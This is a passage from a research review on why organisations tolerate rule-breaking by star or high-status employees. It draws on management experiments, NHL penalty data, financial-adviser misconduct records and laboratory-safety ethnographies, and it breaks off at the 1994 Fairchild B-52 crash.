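Justice and colleagues focused more on what happens after a star goes unpunished. In another experiment, 108 different managers each played the supervisor of seven warehouse managers at a company that made remote-control aeroplanes. A star warehouse manager had earlier charged a private car repair to a warehouse account, and the chief executive had told some participants to discipline the star and others to let it go. Now one of the seven, an average employee called Terry, had done the same thing.

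Participants who had seen the star disciplined gave Terry an average of 73 on the same 100-point scale, while those who had seen the star let off gave him 48. The effect was large (Cohen's f of 0.56), and this time it appeared in what participants said they would do themselves. Those who had seen the star let off also said they would be more likely to tolerate Terry's offence, but the difference in tolerance was not significant when participants were asked what most managers would do.

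If real managers behave like this, selective non-enforcement may soon become general. A leader spares one valued person, the managers below him feel unable to punish anyone else, and the rule drifts towards Gouldner's mock bureaucracy. An investigator a few years later would find that nobody follows the rule and might see no sign that the non-compliance began with favouritism.

However, the experiment does not show that the first offender has to be a star for leniency to weaken discipline. Letting off an ordinary employee might have weakened it just as much, but no participants read about a chief executive who did that.

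Colleagues can also punish an offender by ostracising them. Quade, Greenbaum and Petrenko studied this in three studies with 1,040 people, including more than 300 pairs of supervisors and employees. Unethical employees faced less ostracism when they performed well, according to *Unethical Behavior Tolerated When Production Is Good*, an account of the research by CBIA, a Connecticut business association. Ostracism is not discipline, so this is only indirect evidence about how leaders act. It is more relevant to reporting, since people who still want a high performer's company are probably slower to report them.

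### Hockey coaches who reward penalties

Wakeman, Yang and Moore, in *A (Bounded) Preference for Rule Breakers* (2025), examined people's actual decisions as well as what they say they would do. They first asked American and European authorities for records from the prosecution of banks that had rigged interest rates, but these were effectively unavailable. They instead studied the National Hockey League (NHL), North America's main professional ice-hockey league, where referees record every penalty and coaches decide who plays.

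In ice hockey, a referee sends a player off for two minutes for a minor offence such as tripping an opponent, and for five minutes for a major one such as fighting. His team usually plays one man short during that time. The offence therefore puts the coach's team at an immediate disadvantage, and he can respond by giving the player more or less ice time in later games.

The data cover six seasons and contain 213,850 observations, each of one player in one game. Wakeman and colleagues related a player's penalty minutes in the previous five games to his ice time in the next. They adjusted for his recent performance and the number of games he had played under his coach. They also controlled for each player's lasting qualities, so that the results would not simply reflect differences between good and bad players.

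Players' ice time rose with penalties up to about nine penalty minutes in five games, then fell. It rose by about 0.05 minutes for each penalty minute up to that point and fell by about 0.03 for each one after it. A player who went from no penalty minutes to nine would therefore gain roughly 27 seconds, on an average of nearly 17 minutes. Wakeman and colleagues give the gain as 45 seconds, but 0.05 times nine is 0.45 minutes, so this looks like a mistake. They link the 45 seconds to a salary difference of $865,000. They admit this estimate is crude, and it is probably also too high.

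On the same slopes, a player with 19 penalty minutes would still get slightly more ice time than if he had none. The reported reversal of the preference at extreme levels therefore means that coaches reward him less than a moderate offender, but they don't treat him worse than a clean player.

The link may also arise because players who spend more time on the ice have more chances to commit penalties. If a team-mate's injury moves a winger into the group of players his coach uses most, he has more chances to trip someone, and he will also play more in the next game. His penalties and ice time rise together even if the coach doesn't care about penalties. Wakeman and colleagues did not adjust for how long a player had been on the ice in the earlier five games, so the hockey data alone are weak evidence that coaches reward rule-breaking.

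They also report that the preference disappeared among the most rule-abiding players and teams, in play-off games, and after five straight wins. By this they mean that they could no longer distinguish it from zero. The play-off estimate was a little over half the regular-season one, and its margin of error included both zero and the regular-season figure. The data are therefore too imprecise to conclude that leaders stop indulging rule-breakers when the stakes are high.

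Major penalties are the closest thing to safety violations in these experiments, because most punish conduct that could seriously injure someone. They had no detectable relationship with ice time, which is mildly reassuring, but players incurred so few that a modest effect could have been missed.

### Cheating at dice for the team

To find out why anyone would favour a rule-breaker, Wakeman and colleagues ran an experiment with 224 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for research. Participants believed they were each advising a team of four players, who rolled dice and reported the results honestly, as the rules required. Teams competed on total score, and each player on the winning team would get £2. After three rounds, the adviser picked one player for a bonus round that counted double. In fact, every participant was an adviser, and the researchers had made up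 all the rolls.

Three of the players always reported ordinary results, close to the long-run average of 3.5. The researchers varied only the reports of Player 2.

| Player 2's 15 reported rolls | Seen as cheating (1–7) | Seen as committed (1–7) | Seen as a liability (1–7) | Advisers who chose Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged about 3.5 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3 of 73 (4%) |
| Averaged 5 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 61 of 75 (81%) |
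| All fives | 5.7 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 39 of 76 (51%) |

Advisers thought the moderate cheat was much more committed to the team than an honest player and hardly more of a liability. When Player 2 reported nothing but fives, they thought he was as committed as the moderate cheat, but fewer chose him because they now also saw him as a liability.

The two cheats each reported a total of 75 points over 15 rolls. The player who reported all fives had taken no more than the moderate cheat, but he lost support because his cheating was so obvious that nobody could believe he was honest. Similarly, an engineer who skips safety checks may keep her manager's favour if the lapses could pass for forgetfulness, while a colleague who openly creates the same danger may lose it.

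The comparison between the two cheats is the easiest part of the experiment to interpret. The comparison with the honest player is harder to interpret because, as Wakeman and colleagues acknowledge, advisers stood to gain from choosing a cheat. A player who reports fives is also the best person to send into a round that counts double. On average, advisers rated the moderate cheat's dishonesty near the middle of the scale, so many may have thought they were picking a lucky player.

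The 4% figure is also strange, because with four players reporting almost identical results, one would expect about a quarter of advisers to choose Player 2. Wakeman and colleagues say that advisers chose the moderate cheat 20 times more often than the honest player, but against a baseline of 25% the ratio would be about three to one.

Perceived commitment explains only a small part of the choice. In the study's statistical model, the indirect effect of moderate cheating on selection through perceived commitment was 0.32, while the remaining direct effect was 5.94. The wording of the commitment question also favoured cheats, because "willing to do anything necessary to ensure the team's success" comes close to describing someone who cheats for the team.

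### When value or status does not help

Wakeman and colleagues cite mixed findings on how supervisors rate rule-breakers. Zhan and Liu found that supervisors rated employees favourably for unethical acts meant to help the organisation. Dahling and colleagues found that employees who broke rules for well-meant reasons got worse ratings, particularly for how well they did their tasks.

High status can also lead to harsher punishment. In *Fall from Grace* (2020), Kakkar, Sivanathan and Gobel distinguish status gained through dominance, meaning force or intimidation, from status gained through prestige, meaning that others respect the person's skill. They found that high-status offenders were punished more harshly when people saw them as dominant than when people saw them as prestigious.

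Assumptions about intent could plausibly explain this difference. Observers may assume that a respected surgeon who skips a check had a good medical reason or was tired, but they are more likely to think that a bullying surgeon skipped it because he believed he could. Severity also matters, since the larger theft drew harsher discipline for both stars and average employees. An apparent wish to help the group probably encourages leniency, as it may have done in the dice game, but it doesn't seem to be necessary. Chris's jewellery purchases were clearly not meant to help the printing company, and participants still expected most managers to go easier on the star.

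However, people who judge a rule-breaker harshly do not always treat them harshly. Unlike a participant in an experiment, a head of department may fear retaliation. He may think much worse of a domineering professor than of a modest one and still do less about her, because he is more afraid of how she would respond.

### Nobody in the scenarios could resign

That absence of fear limits almost everything these experiments can show about dependence. The researchers varied sales, bonuses and scores, but none varied the chance that the offender would leave or the difficulty of replacing him, which mattered so much in the earlier comparison of costs. A manager who reads that someone is a top seller may like him more, assume he had a reason, or feel that he has earned some indulgence. Any of these would produce leniency even if the seller were easy to replace.

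The hockey coaches are a partial exception because they had real games to lose. But the referee had already imposed the penalty, so the coach had to decide only what to do with the player afterwards, not whether to enforce the rule.

It is unclear whether real leaders would be more or less lenient than the participants. A real leader could lose half his department's income, so he might favour a valuable rule-breaker by much more than the nine points found in the jewellery experiment. But he might also be stricter, because his board, lawyers and colleagues may find out what he decided, which survey participants don't have to consider.

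Experiments about expenses and dice also can't show whether managers would be more or less forgiving of safety breaches, which usually cause no harm at the time. When Chris bought the jewellery, his manager knew exactly how much money was gone. The head of the chemistry department knows only that a professor worked alone one night and that nothing happened. He may find that easier to forgive than theft, or he may be stricter because someone could have died.

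An experiment that varied only dependence would not be hard to run. Managers would read about the same professor, with the same record and the same breach of the night-work rule. Half would learn that a colleague could take over her grant the next day, and half that the grant would leave with her.

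## Personnel and compliance records

Unlike the managers in the experiments, real employers might lose something by punishing a star employee. Some of their decisions are recorded, and researchers can compare thousands of them. The largest set of records covers American financial advisers, whose breaches cost clients money but seldom put anyone in physical danger.

### Financial advisers with misconduct records

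The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for American securities firms, publishes the job history and disciplinary record of every adviser registered with it. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) uses these records for about 1.2 million people registered between 2005 and 2015. It counts six of FINRA's 23 categories of disciplinary entry as misconduct, including criminal convictions, final sanctions from regulators and customer complaints that ended in a payment.

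By that count, 7.28% of advisers had a misconduct record, and about 0.6% received a new entry each year. The table shows what happened the following year.

| | Advisers with new misconduct | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed with the firm | 52% | 81% |
| Left the firm | 48% | 19% |
| Of those who left, found another advisory job within a year | 44% | 52% |

About half of offenders therefore left. The gap between offenders and other advisers remained when Egan and colleagues compared advisers in the same firm, county and year. But the departure rate may overstate how strict firms were, because some advisers resign rather than being dismissed. One of the six misconduct categories also includes leaving in its definition. FINRA records an "employment separation after allegations" when an adviser resigns or is dismissed after an accusation of wrongdoing, so almost everyone with that entry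 has left.

Honda (2025), in *Financial Adviser Misconduct and Labor Market Penalties*, used records from 2008 to 2018 to separate this category from the others. Advisers with such an entry were 75 percentage points more likely to leave than advisers without one. For all other kinds of misconduct together, the increase was 10 points, on an average departure rate of about 17%. Most advisers seem to keep their jobs after a settled customer complaint or a regulator's sanction, so the claim that half of offenders lose their jobs greatly overstates how strict firms are.

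Anyone can look up an adviser's record, yet offenders who left were only a little less likely than other leavers to find another advisory job. However, they joined smaller firms that paid almost $15,000 a year less, compared with others who had left the same firm at the same time. A breach of an internal safety policy may never appear on a public record, and would then probably do less damage to someone's outside options.

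Firms also differed in how much misconduct they tolerated. At the average firm, misconduct raised an adviser's chance of leaving by roughly 33 percentage points. At a firm with a misconduct rate one standard deviation above average, the increase was 24 points. Firms with more misconduct also hired more offenders from other firms. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary households than at those that served only wealthy or institutional clients. A firm that is lenient with all its advisers is closer to Gouldner's mock bureaucracy than to selective non-enforcement, so the useful comparison is between people within one firm.

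### Do higher earners keep their jobs?

If firms hold back from disciplining advisers because they depend on them, advisers who bring in more money should be more likely to keep their jobs after misconduct. Egan and colleagues report that advisers who stayed after misconduct brought in an average of $659,000 a year, against $607,000 for those who left.

Egan and colleagues compare this $52,000 difference with the risk of keeping an offender. Advisers with recent misconduct were about 10 percentage points more likely than others to offend in the following year, and the average settlement was $550,000, so keeping one costs an expected $55,000 in that year. Because the two sums are close, the researchers suggest that the average firm punishes misconduct roughly as much as its profits justify.

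This calculation is too rough to support that conclusion. A firm that dismisses an adviser loses the income from her clients, less her pay and whatever a replacement would bring in. That loss could be almost nothing or several hundred thousand dollars, and the gap between advisers who stayed and those who left does not measure it. The $55,000 figure also depends on a small number of very large settlements, since the median was $40,000.

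A more basic problem is that the revenue figures date from 2016 and cover only advisers who were still in the industry then. An adviser whose firm pushed her out in 2010 may have brought in less revenue in 2016 because she lost clients when she moved. Egan and colleagues also found that productive advisers were less likely to leave their firms, but that result appears to cover all departures, not just those after misconduct.

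The best-known records on this question provide only weak evidence of leniency towards high earners. A proper test would need each adviser's revenue in the year before the breach. Honda's more recent study has data on experience, tenure and qualifications, but not on revenue.

### Leniency towards one's own group

Sanctions may also depend on who the offender is, for reasons unrelated to their value to the organisation. In *When Harry Fired Sally*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2022) found that after misconduct women were 20% more likely than men to lose their jobs and 30% less likely to find new ones. Differences in productivity, occupation or type of misconduct did not explain the gap. In an earlier version of the paper, they also reported that women's misconduct had cost 20% less than men's and that women were much less likely to reoffend.

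The gap shrank at firms with more female managers. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2017) concluded in the working paper that managers are more forgiving towards people of their own gender or ethnic group. If they are right, this selective enforcement doesn't come from dependence on the employee, and it is more like protecting allies than protecting stars.

Honda disputes the finding about women. He reproduced the gap, but it disappeared when he removed the entries for departures after allegations. Based on the annual rates he reports, those departures make up roughly 47% of women's misconduct entries and 32% of men's. Women's combined figures therefore look worse even if firms treat women and men alike after the same kind of entry.

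That doesn't settle the matter, because employers create those entries. If firms were quicker to accuse women and push them out, the bias would appear as extra entries in the category Honda set aside. He checked whether women with another kind of entry, such as a customer dispute, were more likely than men to get a departure entry as well, and found no sign that they were. But a man whose firm quietly dropped an accusation would have no entry of either kind.

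In the same analysis, non-white advisers were still about 24% more likely than white advisers to leave after misconduct. Honda used software that infers race from names, which misclassifies some advisers. Without revenue figures, he also can't rule out that firms were sparing their bigger earners.

### Productive workers who do harm

Housman and Minor (2015), in *Toxic Workers*, studied more than 50,000 workers at 11 firms. Human Resources Online gives the exact number as 58,542 and reports that firms had dismissed about 5% of them for toxic behaviour. According to a summary by SIOE, a society of economists who study organisations, the paper defines a toxic worker as someone dismissed for an egregious violation of company policy, such as harassment, violence, fraud or falsifying documents.

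Their best-known result is that a firm saves an estimated $12,489 by avoiding a toxic worker but gains only $5,303 by hiring someone in the top 1% for productivity (Harvard Gazette, *Beware of those toxic co-workers*, 2015). Zillman (2015) explains in *Don’t Focus on Hiring a Superstar. Just Avoid Toxic Workers* that the larger figure is the cost of replacing colleagues who quit because of the toxic worker. It leaves out lawsuits, regulators' penalties and the effect of low morale, which would raise it.

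The figure also appears to be based only on colleagues' departures, without subtracting the output a firm usually gives up by avoiding a toxic worker. Housman and Minor found that such workers tended to be more productive than their peers.

The comparison also comes from jobs in which an outstanding worker is worth about $5,000 more than an average one. The head of the chemistry department can't infer from these figures that he would be better off without his principal investigator and her grants.

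Housman and Minor suggest that high productivity could explain why toxic workers keep their jobs as long as they do, and Minor told the Harvard Gazette that managers might look the other way. This is a plausible interpretation of their finding that workers who were eventually dismissed had been productive, but they did not observe managers learning of earlier breaches and ignoring them.

The definition also counts a productive harasser as an ordinary worker if his manager protects him from dismissal. If firms mostly protect their most productive offenders, misconduct and productivity are more closely linked than Housman and Minor could detect.

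### Hand hygiene among doctors and nurses

Hospitals require staff to clean their hands before and after touching a patient, and at several other moments, to prevent the spread of infection. Researchers have watched thousands of staff to measure compliance. A 2010 systematic review of 96 studies by Vicki Erasmus and colleagues found median compliance of 48% among nurses and 32% among physicians. A later review, *The effect of behavioural interventions targeting hand hygiene practices among nurses*, also reports that compliance is typically below 50% and highest among nurses.

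There are more ordinary explanations for why physicians ignore the rule than that nobody dares to correct them. Physicians usually have more power in a hospital than nurses, but that alone doesn't show that power is the reason.

In *Hand hygiene in surgery in Benin*, an observational study, staff cleaned their hands more often after contact with a patient or body fluids than before touching a patient, as if they were mainly protecting themselves. Erasmus and colleagues found the same pattern, with 21% compliance before contact and 47% after. Physicians and nurses touch patients for different reasons, so suppose that 70% of the moments when physicians should clean their hands come before contact, compared with 30% for nurses. With these invented shares, the two rates would produce overall compliance of 29% for physicians and 39% for nurses. That would account for 10 of the 16 points between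 the professions, even though both behave identically at each kind of moment in this example.

*Hand hygiene knowledge, attitude, barriers and improvement measures among healthcare workers*, a survey of Korean hospitals, gives some reason to doubt that this explains everything. Physicians reported the lowest compliance even at the same kinds of moment, such as before or after touching a patient. However, the staff rated themselves, and their average of 84% is so far above what observers record elsewhere that many of them were probably too generous. At one of the hospitals, the professions did not differ significantly.

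Workload could also matter, because compliance tends to fall when staff are busy. A physician who examines fifteen patients in an hour may have to clean her hands up to thirty times. Nurses are also busy, so a fair comparison would need the number of required hand-cleanings per hour for each profession.

An observer on a ward sees the same nurses for hours but sees physicians only during rounds, so nurses have more time to notice that they are being watched and adjust their behaviour. Electronic monitoring can remove the visible observer, but it has its own difficulties.

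Even if physicians really do comply less, compliance rates don't show whether the hospital excuses them when they break the rule. Profession is also a poor measure of how much a hospital depends on someone, because it can replace a junior doctor on a short rotation more easily than a specialist nurse whom the operating theatre can't run without. Researchers would learn more by watching a senior surgeon and a junior doctor at the same bedside and recording whether anyone corrected either of them.

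### Members of Parliament and their expenses

High status can hurt an offender when outsiders do the judging. In May 2009 the *Daily Telegraph* began publishing leaked details of expenses claimed by British Members of Parliament (MPs). Scott Graffin and colleagues studied the scandal in *Falls from Grace and the Hazards of High Status* (2013) and found that the press was more likely to single out high-status MPs for inappropriate claims than less prominent MPs.

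A newspaper doesn't need a minister's services the way a prime minister does, so the finding fits the prediction that valued people lose their advantage when the person judging them doesn't depend on them. But it is not a clean test, because reporters prefer famous names, as their readers do, and bad publicity is different from a formal sanction.

Before the leak, House of Commons officials had approved and paid many of the claims that later caused outrage. Anyone who studied the official files in 2008 would have found little sign of wrongdoing by MPs of any rank.

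### Breaches that never reach the file

Nearly all of these records leave out breaches that nobody reported. In the earlier example of technicians and professors, those gaps made a lenient head look strict. They can also hide that one group breaks the rule more often.

Suppose a university has 100 technicians and 100 principal investigators, all bound by the night-work rule. Colleagues report half of the technicians who break it but only a quarter of the principal investigators who do. The university then punishes 80% of those reported in each group.

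| | Technicians | Principal investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 20 | 40 |
| Appear in the records | 10 | 10 |
| Received a punishment | 8 | 8 |
| Punished, as a share of those recorded | 80% | 80% |
| Punished, as a share of all who broke the rule | 40% | 20% |

The principal investigators broke the rule twice as often as the other group, and those who broke it were half as likely to be punished. But a researcher with access to the files would find that 10% of each group broke the rule and that the university treated them equally, because some breaches are missing from the files. Adjusting for age, experience or field would not reveal the difference, and data from a larger university would only make the wrong answer look more precise.

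The adviser records are less vulnerable than most because several kinds of people can add to them. About half of the misconduct entries come from customers who won a payment, and they have no reason to protect an adviser who earns a lot for the firm. Egan and colleagues found more misconduct at firms that serve ordinary households, both in cases started by customers and in cases started by firms and regulators, so the result did not simply reflect customers who complained more.

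A similar comparison could test whether firms protect high earners. If customers complained about high earners as often as about other advisers, but firms rarely reported their high earners, that would suggest the firms were shielding them. Even these records are incomplete, because advisers can sometimes get entries removed.

Often nobody complains about a safety breach the way an angry customer would. Random laboratory inspections could partly fill that gap. In the example above, inspectors would catch principal investigators breaking the rule about twice as often as they would catch technicians.

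## Ethnographies of workplaces where experts resist safety rules

Ethnographers can often show what an inspector and an offender say to each other after a breach, because they may be there when someone breaks a rule and a colleague decides what to do about it. Random inspections can catch unreported breaches, but they don't show these conversations. The most useful studies here come from a gypsum plant in the late 1940s and from university laboratories about fifty years later.

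### The gypsum plant

Between 1948 and 1951, Gouldner and some of his students studied an American company's gypsum mine and wallboard factory. About 75 men worked underground and about 150 people on the surface. The researchers watched them work, read company documents and conducted 174 interviews.

Gouldner's main example of mock bureaucracy was the plant's no-smoking rule. Workers and managers smoked despite the signs. The rule came from the fire insurer, so neither side regarded it as its own. When the insurer's inspector was due, managers warned the workers, who stopped smoking until he had gone. Anyone who read only the inspector's reports would probably have thought the plant enforced the rule.

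Supervisors were lenient about other things too. They didn't press people who were keeping up with their work, they gave offenders second chances, and they let workers take materials home for repairs. Gouldner called this the "indulgency pattern". Workers thought decent supervisors behaved this way, and they cooperated in return. When a new manager began enforcing the rules, they felt he had broken an agreement, and their resentment contributed to a wildcat strike in 1950. A leader who inherits a lenient arrangement may therefore meet more resistance when enforcing a rule than one who enforced it from the start.

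Managers' treatment of the miners came closest to selective non-enforcement. They applied the rule against unexcused absence much more firmly on the surface than underground, although miners often missed shifts, especially after payday. Gouldner gave several reasons: miners openly resisted supervision and backed each other up, they believed that men who faced danger should decide how to work, and managers had come to think that miners would never change. If miners were also harder to replace, managers' dependence on them could explain the same leniency, but the study doesn't separate these explanations.

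As Catino explains, Gouldner thought workers and managers would both support safety rules, because workers don't want to get hurt and managers don't want production to stop. This reasoning holds best when the person who follows the rule is also the one in danger. A scientist who thinks her own method is safe, or whose experiment mainly endangers her students, has less reason to support the rule.

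### Safety coordinators at Eastern University

The two most detailed laboratory studies took place at "Eastern University", a pseudonym for an American research university with more than 500 laboratories. In 1999 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected it for five days and recorded over 3,000 violations. The EPA and the university both regarded all but one as minor. The main failure was that nobody could say who was responsible for what. The university avoided a fine by agreeing to build a new safety management system.

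In *Governing the gap*, Huising and Silbey (2011) followed the introduction of this system from 2001 to 2007 with a team of ethnographers who observed scientists, administrators and safety specialists. The article concentrates on the coordinators, new staff whom departments hired to inspect laboratories and persuade scientists to correct problems. The coordinators knew laboratory work but lacked the specialists' expertise. The specialists mostly ignored them, and so did the department chairs they reported to, unless there was an accident or a persistent breach.

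One of the coordinators' first problems was what scientists could pour down the sink. Some were pouring away chemical waste because they believed that equipment in the basement purified it, a belief one coordinator called "alchemy in the basement". By questioning maintenance staff and looking at building plans, the coordinators learned that one old building had treated its waste water, and that some buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips to neutralise acid. Later renovations had removed or disconnected many of the tanks. Scientists had kept the habit when they moved laboratories, and had taught it to younger colleagues. They were following a practice that had been legitimate in another building, though they might have been described as careless in a disciplinary file.

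The coordinators had a sticker listing 11 categories of substance that could go down the drain put above laboratory sinks across the university. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory, and that this one would send more waste than necessary to the contractor. The coordinators accepted both points but thought a simple rule would improve compliance overall.

Huising and Silbey call this approach "relational regulation". Compliance staff learn how people, buildings and work depend on one another and use that knowledge to keep practice close to the rules, without expecting a perfect match. In the seventh year after the settlement, the EPA declared the university compliant, while acknowledging that people did not follow every rule all the time.

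This is a real success, but it is less relevant to powerful offenders than it may seem, because the scientists at the sinks were confused about the rule. A sticker would do much less to stop a professor who understood the rule and defied it.

### Two groups of safety officers in the same laboratories

*To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) compares two groups of safety officers at Eastern. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw biological ones. The groups had similar qualifications and formal powers, and 71 laboratories had to deal with both. Huising shadowed them five days a week for four months, often helping with the work, and then returned several days a month for 22 months. She also conducted 61 interviews.

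| | Health physicists | Biosafety officers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work, such as collecting waste | Did it themselves | Left it to contractors, maintenance staff and the laboratories |
| Visits to each laboratory | Two or three times a month | Once a year, for inspection and training |
| Researchers' complaints during the study | 7 | 13 |
| Complaints settled inside the laboratory | 7 | 2 |
| What managers did | Left them alone | Made them write down their procedures and gave some of their work to others |

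Huising argues that menial work gave the health physicists a reason to be in the laboratories, where they learned who was under pressure and who had slept through the training. It also let them do favours. They lent a professor their own laboratory space when a renovation forced him out of his, and the most senior of them climbed into a filthy vent room to change the filters. They rarely relaxed the rules, but researchers who felt indebted to them were more willing to comply. Huising compares this to Gouldner's indulgency pattern, although the health physicists offered their labour rather than overlooking breaches as Gouldner's supervisors did.

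Health physicists and biosafety officers both told researchers to keep laboratory doors closed, which annoyed people who were carrying things in and out all day. A health physicist who found a door open listened to the complaints, repeated the rule, told a researcher with a grin that he was watching her, and came back to check over the next two days. The biosafety officers reprimanded people at the annual inspection. Researchers eventually complained about the biosafety rule to the coordinators, who asked which regulation required it. None did, so the university changed the policy. Nobody asked the health physicists the same question, because no complaint about their rule had reached a manager. Good relationships between safety staff and researchers can apparently protect a rule from scrutiny whether or not it is necessary.

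The study shows convincingly how the health physicists kept researchers' cooperation, but not that researchers handled radioactive materials more safely than biological ones. Huising traced complaints and control over work, not rates of compliance, and she reports no difference between the two approaches in recorded accidents or failures before the new system arrived. Comparing the approaches in the same 71 laboratories also doesn't control for differences between the hazards. A Geiger counter makes a radioactive spill easy to find, which probably makes a health physicist's correction harder to dispute.

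### How a breach stays inside the laboratory

During the study, a health physicist found a contaminated hypodermic needle in the wrong container, where it could have injured someone. A researcher told him that the training had said to put it there and was confusing anyway. He listened, told her to move the needles to a proper container, and said that everyone in the laboratory needed retraining. His group retrained them within a week, and the managers never heard about it.

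Safety officers have considerable formal power, because a laboratory needs a licence to use regulated materials and can lose it, but in practice principal investigators controlled their laboratories and could ignore the officers or make their work difficult. One faculty member introduced a health physicist to his laboratory by saying, "This is Mike, and he is here to tell you about some bullshit." Huising and Silbey, in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, add that outsiders find scientific work hard to understand and that universities' practices are only loosely connected to their written policies.

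The officers also had to be careful with junior researchers, who could complain to the principal investigator at the next lab meeting. Huising concludes that everyone in the lab in effect outranked the safety staff. A scientist's power may therefore protect her staff as well as herself. In the chemistry department, a technician in the professor's group might escape a warning that a technician elsewhere would get.

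An officer in this position has little to gain from calling a breach misconduct. If the officer calls it a training problem, the researcher saves face and the needles are kept out of the rubbish. Lack of training may indeed be the cause, but training doesn't address someone who knew the rule and ignored it. If nobody records the breach, the next one can also look like a first offence. The health physicists partly avoided this problem by keeping what Huising calls a "collective verbal dossier" on each laboratory, though it would be lost if they all left.

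The health physicist enforced the rule by finding the breach, identifying who was responsible and imposing a correction. Missing records can therefore hide enforcement as well as breaches.

The people at the bench had to correct the problem. Principal investigators submitted the safety plans for their experiments, but students, technicians and junior scientists handled the materials and the waste. The biosafety officers dealt almost entirely with one designated contact in each laboratory on their annual visits. This is partly sensible, because the people who do the work need to know the rules. But a student can't change the deadlines or the budget that may have led to the breach, and is often closest to the hazard, as in the accidents at UCLA and Texas Tech.

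Information about safety problems does not reach anyone who could discipline the principal investigator. When officers fix a problem on the spot, one explained, "No one complains, there is no record, no one outside the laboratory knows". This suited the health physicists, who wanted to keep managers out of their work. The supervisor in Tirole's model also hides evidence from his superiors, though the health physicists gained independence and cooperation rather than a share of anyone's profits.

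The chairs at Eastern paid little attention until something went wrong. A lack of time could explain this, but so could deliberate ignorance. A chair who learns that a valued professor keeps breaking a rule must either confront her or be ready to explain why he didn't, so he has a reason to avoid finding out. However, neither study shows a chair avoiding information for this reason, and the managers in charge of the new system actively collected complaints because they wanted control over the officers' work.

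### Experts who take charge of the rule

Gray and Silbey (2014), in *Governing Inside the Organization*, drew on ethnographic research in laboratories, trucking and manufacturing. According to The Regulatory Review's *How Do Industry Insiders View Regulations?* (2012), the manufacturing site was a unionised Canadian factory that made steel and car parts. Gray and Silbey found that people saw the regulator as a threat, an ally or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their autonomy and how often they dealt with regulators. People in the same organisation could therefore respond differently to the same rule.

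A principal investigator who has great autonomy and seldom meets an inspector might well see the inspector as an obstacle to her work, while a technician who could lose his job might see the inspector as a threat. If so, the person with the most power to change how a laboratory works would fear the regulator least. This is an extrapolation, and Gray and Silbey offer the link between these views and actual compliance as a hypothesis for others to test. They also criticise earlier research for treating each firm as a single actor and rarely mentioning power or inequality inside it. This may be one reason why research on regulation contains so little about star employees.

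Experts who can decide what a rule means don't have to resist it openly. Evans and Silbey (2021), in *Co-Opting Regulation*, examine professionals who keep control by choosing when to rely on legal rules and when to rely on expert knowledge. *Resisting or Governing Risk* similarly argues that contests within a profession can let its powerful members claim authority over rules that would otherwise threaten their autonomy.

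Suppose the chemistry professor sits on the committee that interprets the night-work rule. She could insist on its exact wording when a rival's laboratory breaks it, but appeal to her experience when her own laboratory does. Each decision might look reasonable in the minutes, so only someone who compared decisions across laboratories would notice the inconsistency.

### Whether accommodation makes experts safer

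Researchers disagree about whether such flexibility is a failure of enforcement. Huising and Silbey describe older studies that found that officials with too much discretion enforce rules laxly and inconsistently, and often end up serving the people they are supposed to control. A critic in that tradition might say that the health physicists had become too friendly with the laboratories to report them. Huising and Silbey reply that no written rule can anticipate every situation, so someone always has to adapt it. For example, the city's fire regulations required clear corridors at Eastern, but when a coordinator asked how many feet that meant, a safety specialist could answer only for one corridor at a time. *Resilience in the Middle* (2013), an ethnographic study of HIV treatment and research, likewise found that regulated organisations put a lot of work into interpreting the rules.

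Catino argues that some violations are inevitable. He attributes them to "decoupling", a mismatch between the methods rules prescribe and what people need to do to get the job done. He expects violations to be most common where a rule fits the work badly and the people bound by it dislike it, and least common where it fits and they accept it.

In the Brandizzo case, the authorisation procedure used paper forms and messages dictated over the telephone, and late work could bring financial penalties. Crews that started early relied on a warning to get off the track, and one victim's phone recorded the instruction "If I say train, go that way". Catino's other case concerns factions bargaining over judicial appointments. In both cases, those responsible for enforcing the rules tolerated the practice until a disaster or a scandal exposed it. Catino concludes that organisations should make their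 rules fit the work and win support for them, instead of using punishment alone.

"Inevitable" is too strong for Brandizzo, where the crew could have accepted the delay and waited for clearance. Catino also chose two cases in which the rules had failed, so the cases show that rules that fit the work badly can produce violations, but not how often they do. Experts can also break a rule because it is inconvenient and nobody will stop them, even if it fits their work well.

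Much of the disagreement depends on what the safety staff accommodate. The sticker at Eastern was public, applied to every laboratory and was stricter than the law required in some buildings. The health physicist who found the needle was flexible about blame but still removed the danger. At Brandizzo, supervisors tolerated the danger. Flexibility about methods and blame can make experts safer, particularly if they would otherwise hide their mistakes, but if the danger remains, the rule has not been enforced, however well safety staff and experts get along.

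According to Huising and Silbey, the relational approach also requires a credible threat of outside inspection, unscheduled time and freedom from close supervision. They therefore don't offer relationships as a substitute for sanctions. But the EPA's threat was directed at the university, so an individual professor had only an indirect reason to cooperate.

The laboratory studies are also not fully independent of one another. Silbey co-wrote most of them, Evans helped with the research for *Governing the gap*, and the two most detailed studies describe the same university. The university's leaders were unusually committed to safety and spent heavily on it, so a less willing employer would probably do worse. Huising notes that her findings may not hold where experts don't outrank the safety staff.

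The reasons for settling breaches quietly probably apply wherever safety staff need the cooperation of the people they oversee. That arrangement is common. *Accountability infrastructures* (Huising and Silbey, 2021) reports that newer models of regulation since the 1980s have left much of the enforcement to the regulated organisation.

It is less clear that the principal investigators' power at Eastern came from the university's dependence on their grants. Universities give professors a great deal of autonomy whether or not they bring in money, so the safety officers may have been deferring to rank. To tell these explanations apart, an ethnographer would have to watch the same officer handle the same kind of breach in a laboratory with large grants and in one about to lose its funding.

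## Inquiries into accidents and losses

The studies at Eastern University couldn't establish what department chairs knew about a professor's breaches. After a death or a very large loss, investigators can demand documents and question leaders, so official inquiries often provide the best evidence that a leader knew of a breach, could have acted and did not. They provide less evidence about how the same leader would have treated someone less valuable to the organisation.

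### The B-52 at Fairchild Air Force Base

On 24 June 1994 a B-52 bomber crashed at Fairchild Air Force Base in Washington State during a rehearsal for an air show, killing the four officers on board. The pilot, Lieutenant Colonel Arthur "Bud" Holland, was flying a tight turn around the control tower at about 250 feet when the aircraft banked past 90 degrees, stalled and hit the ground.

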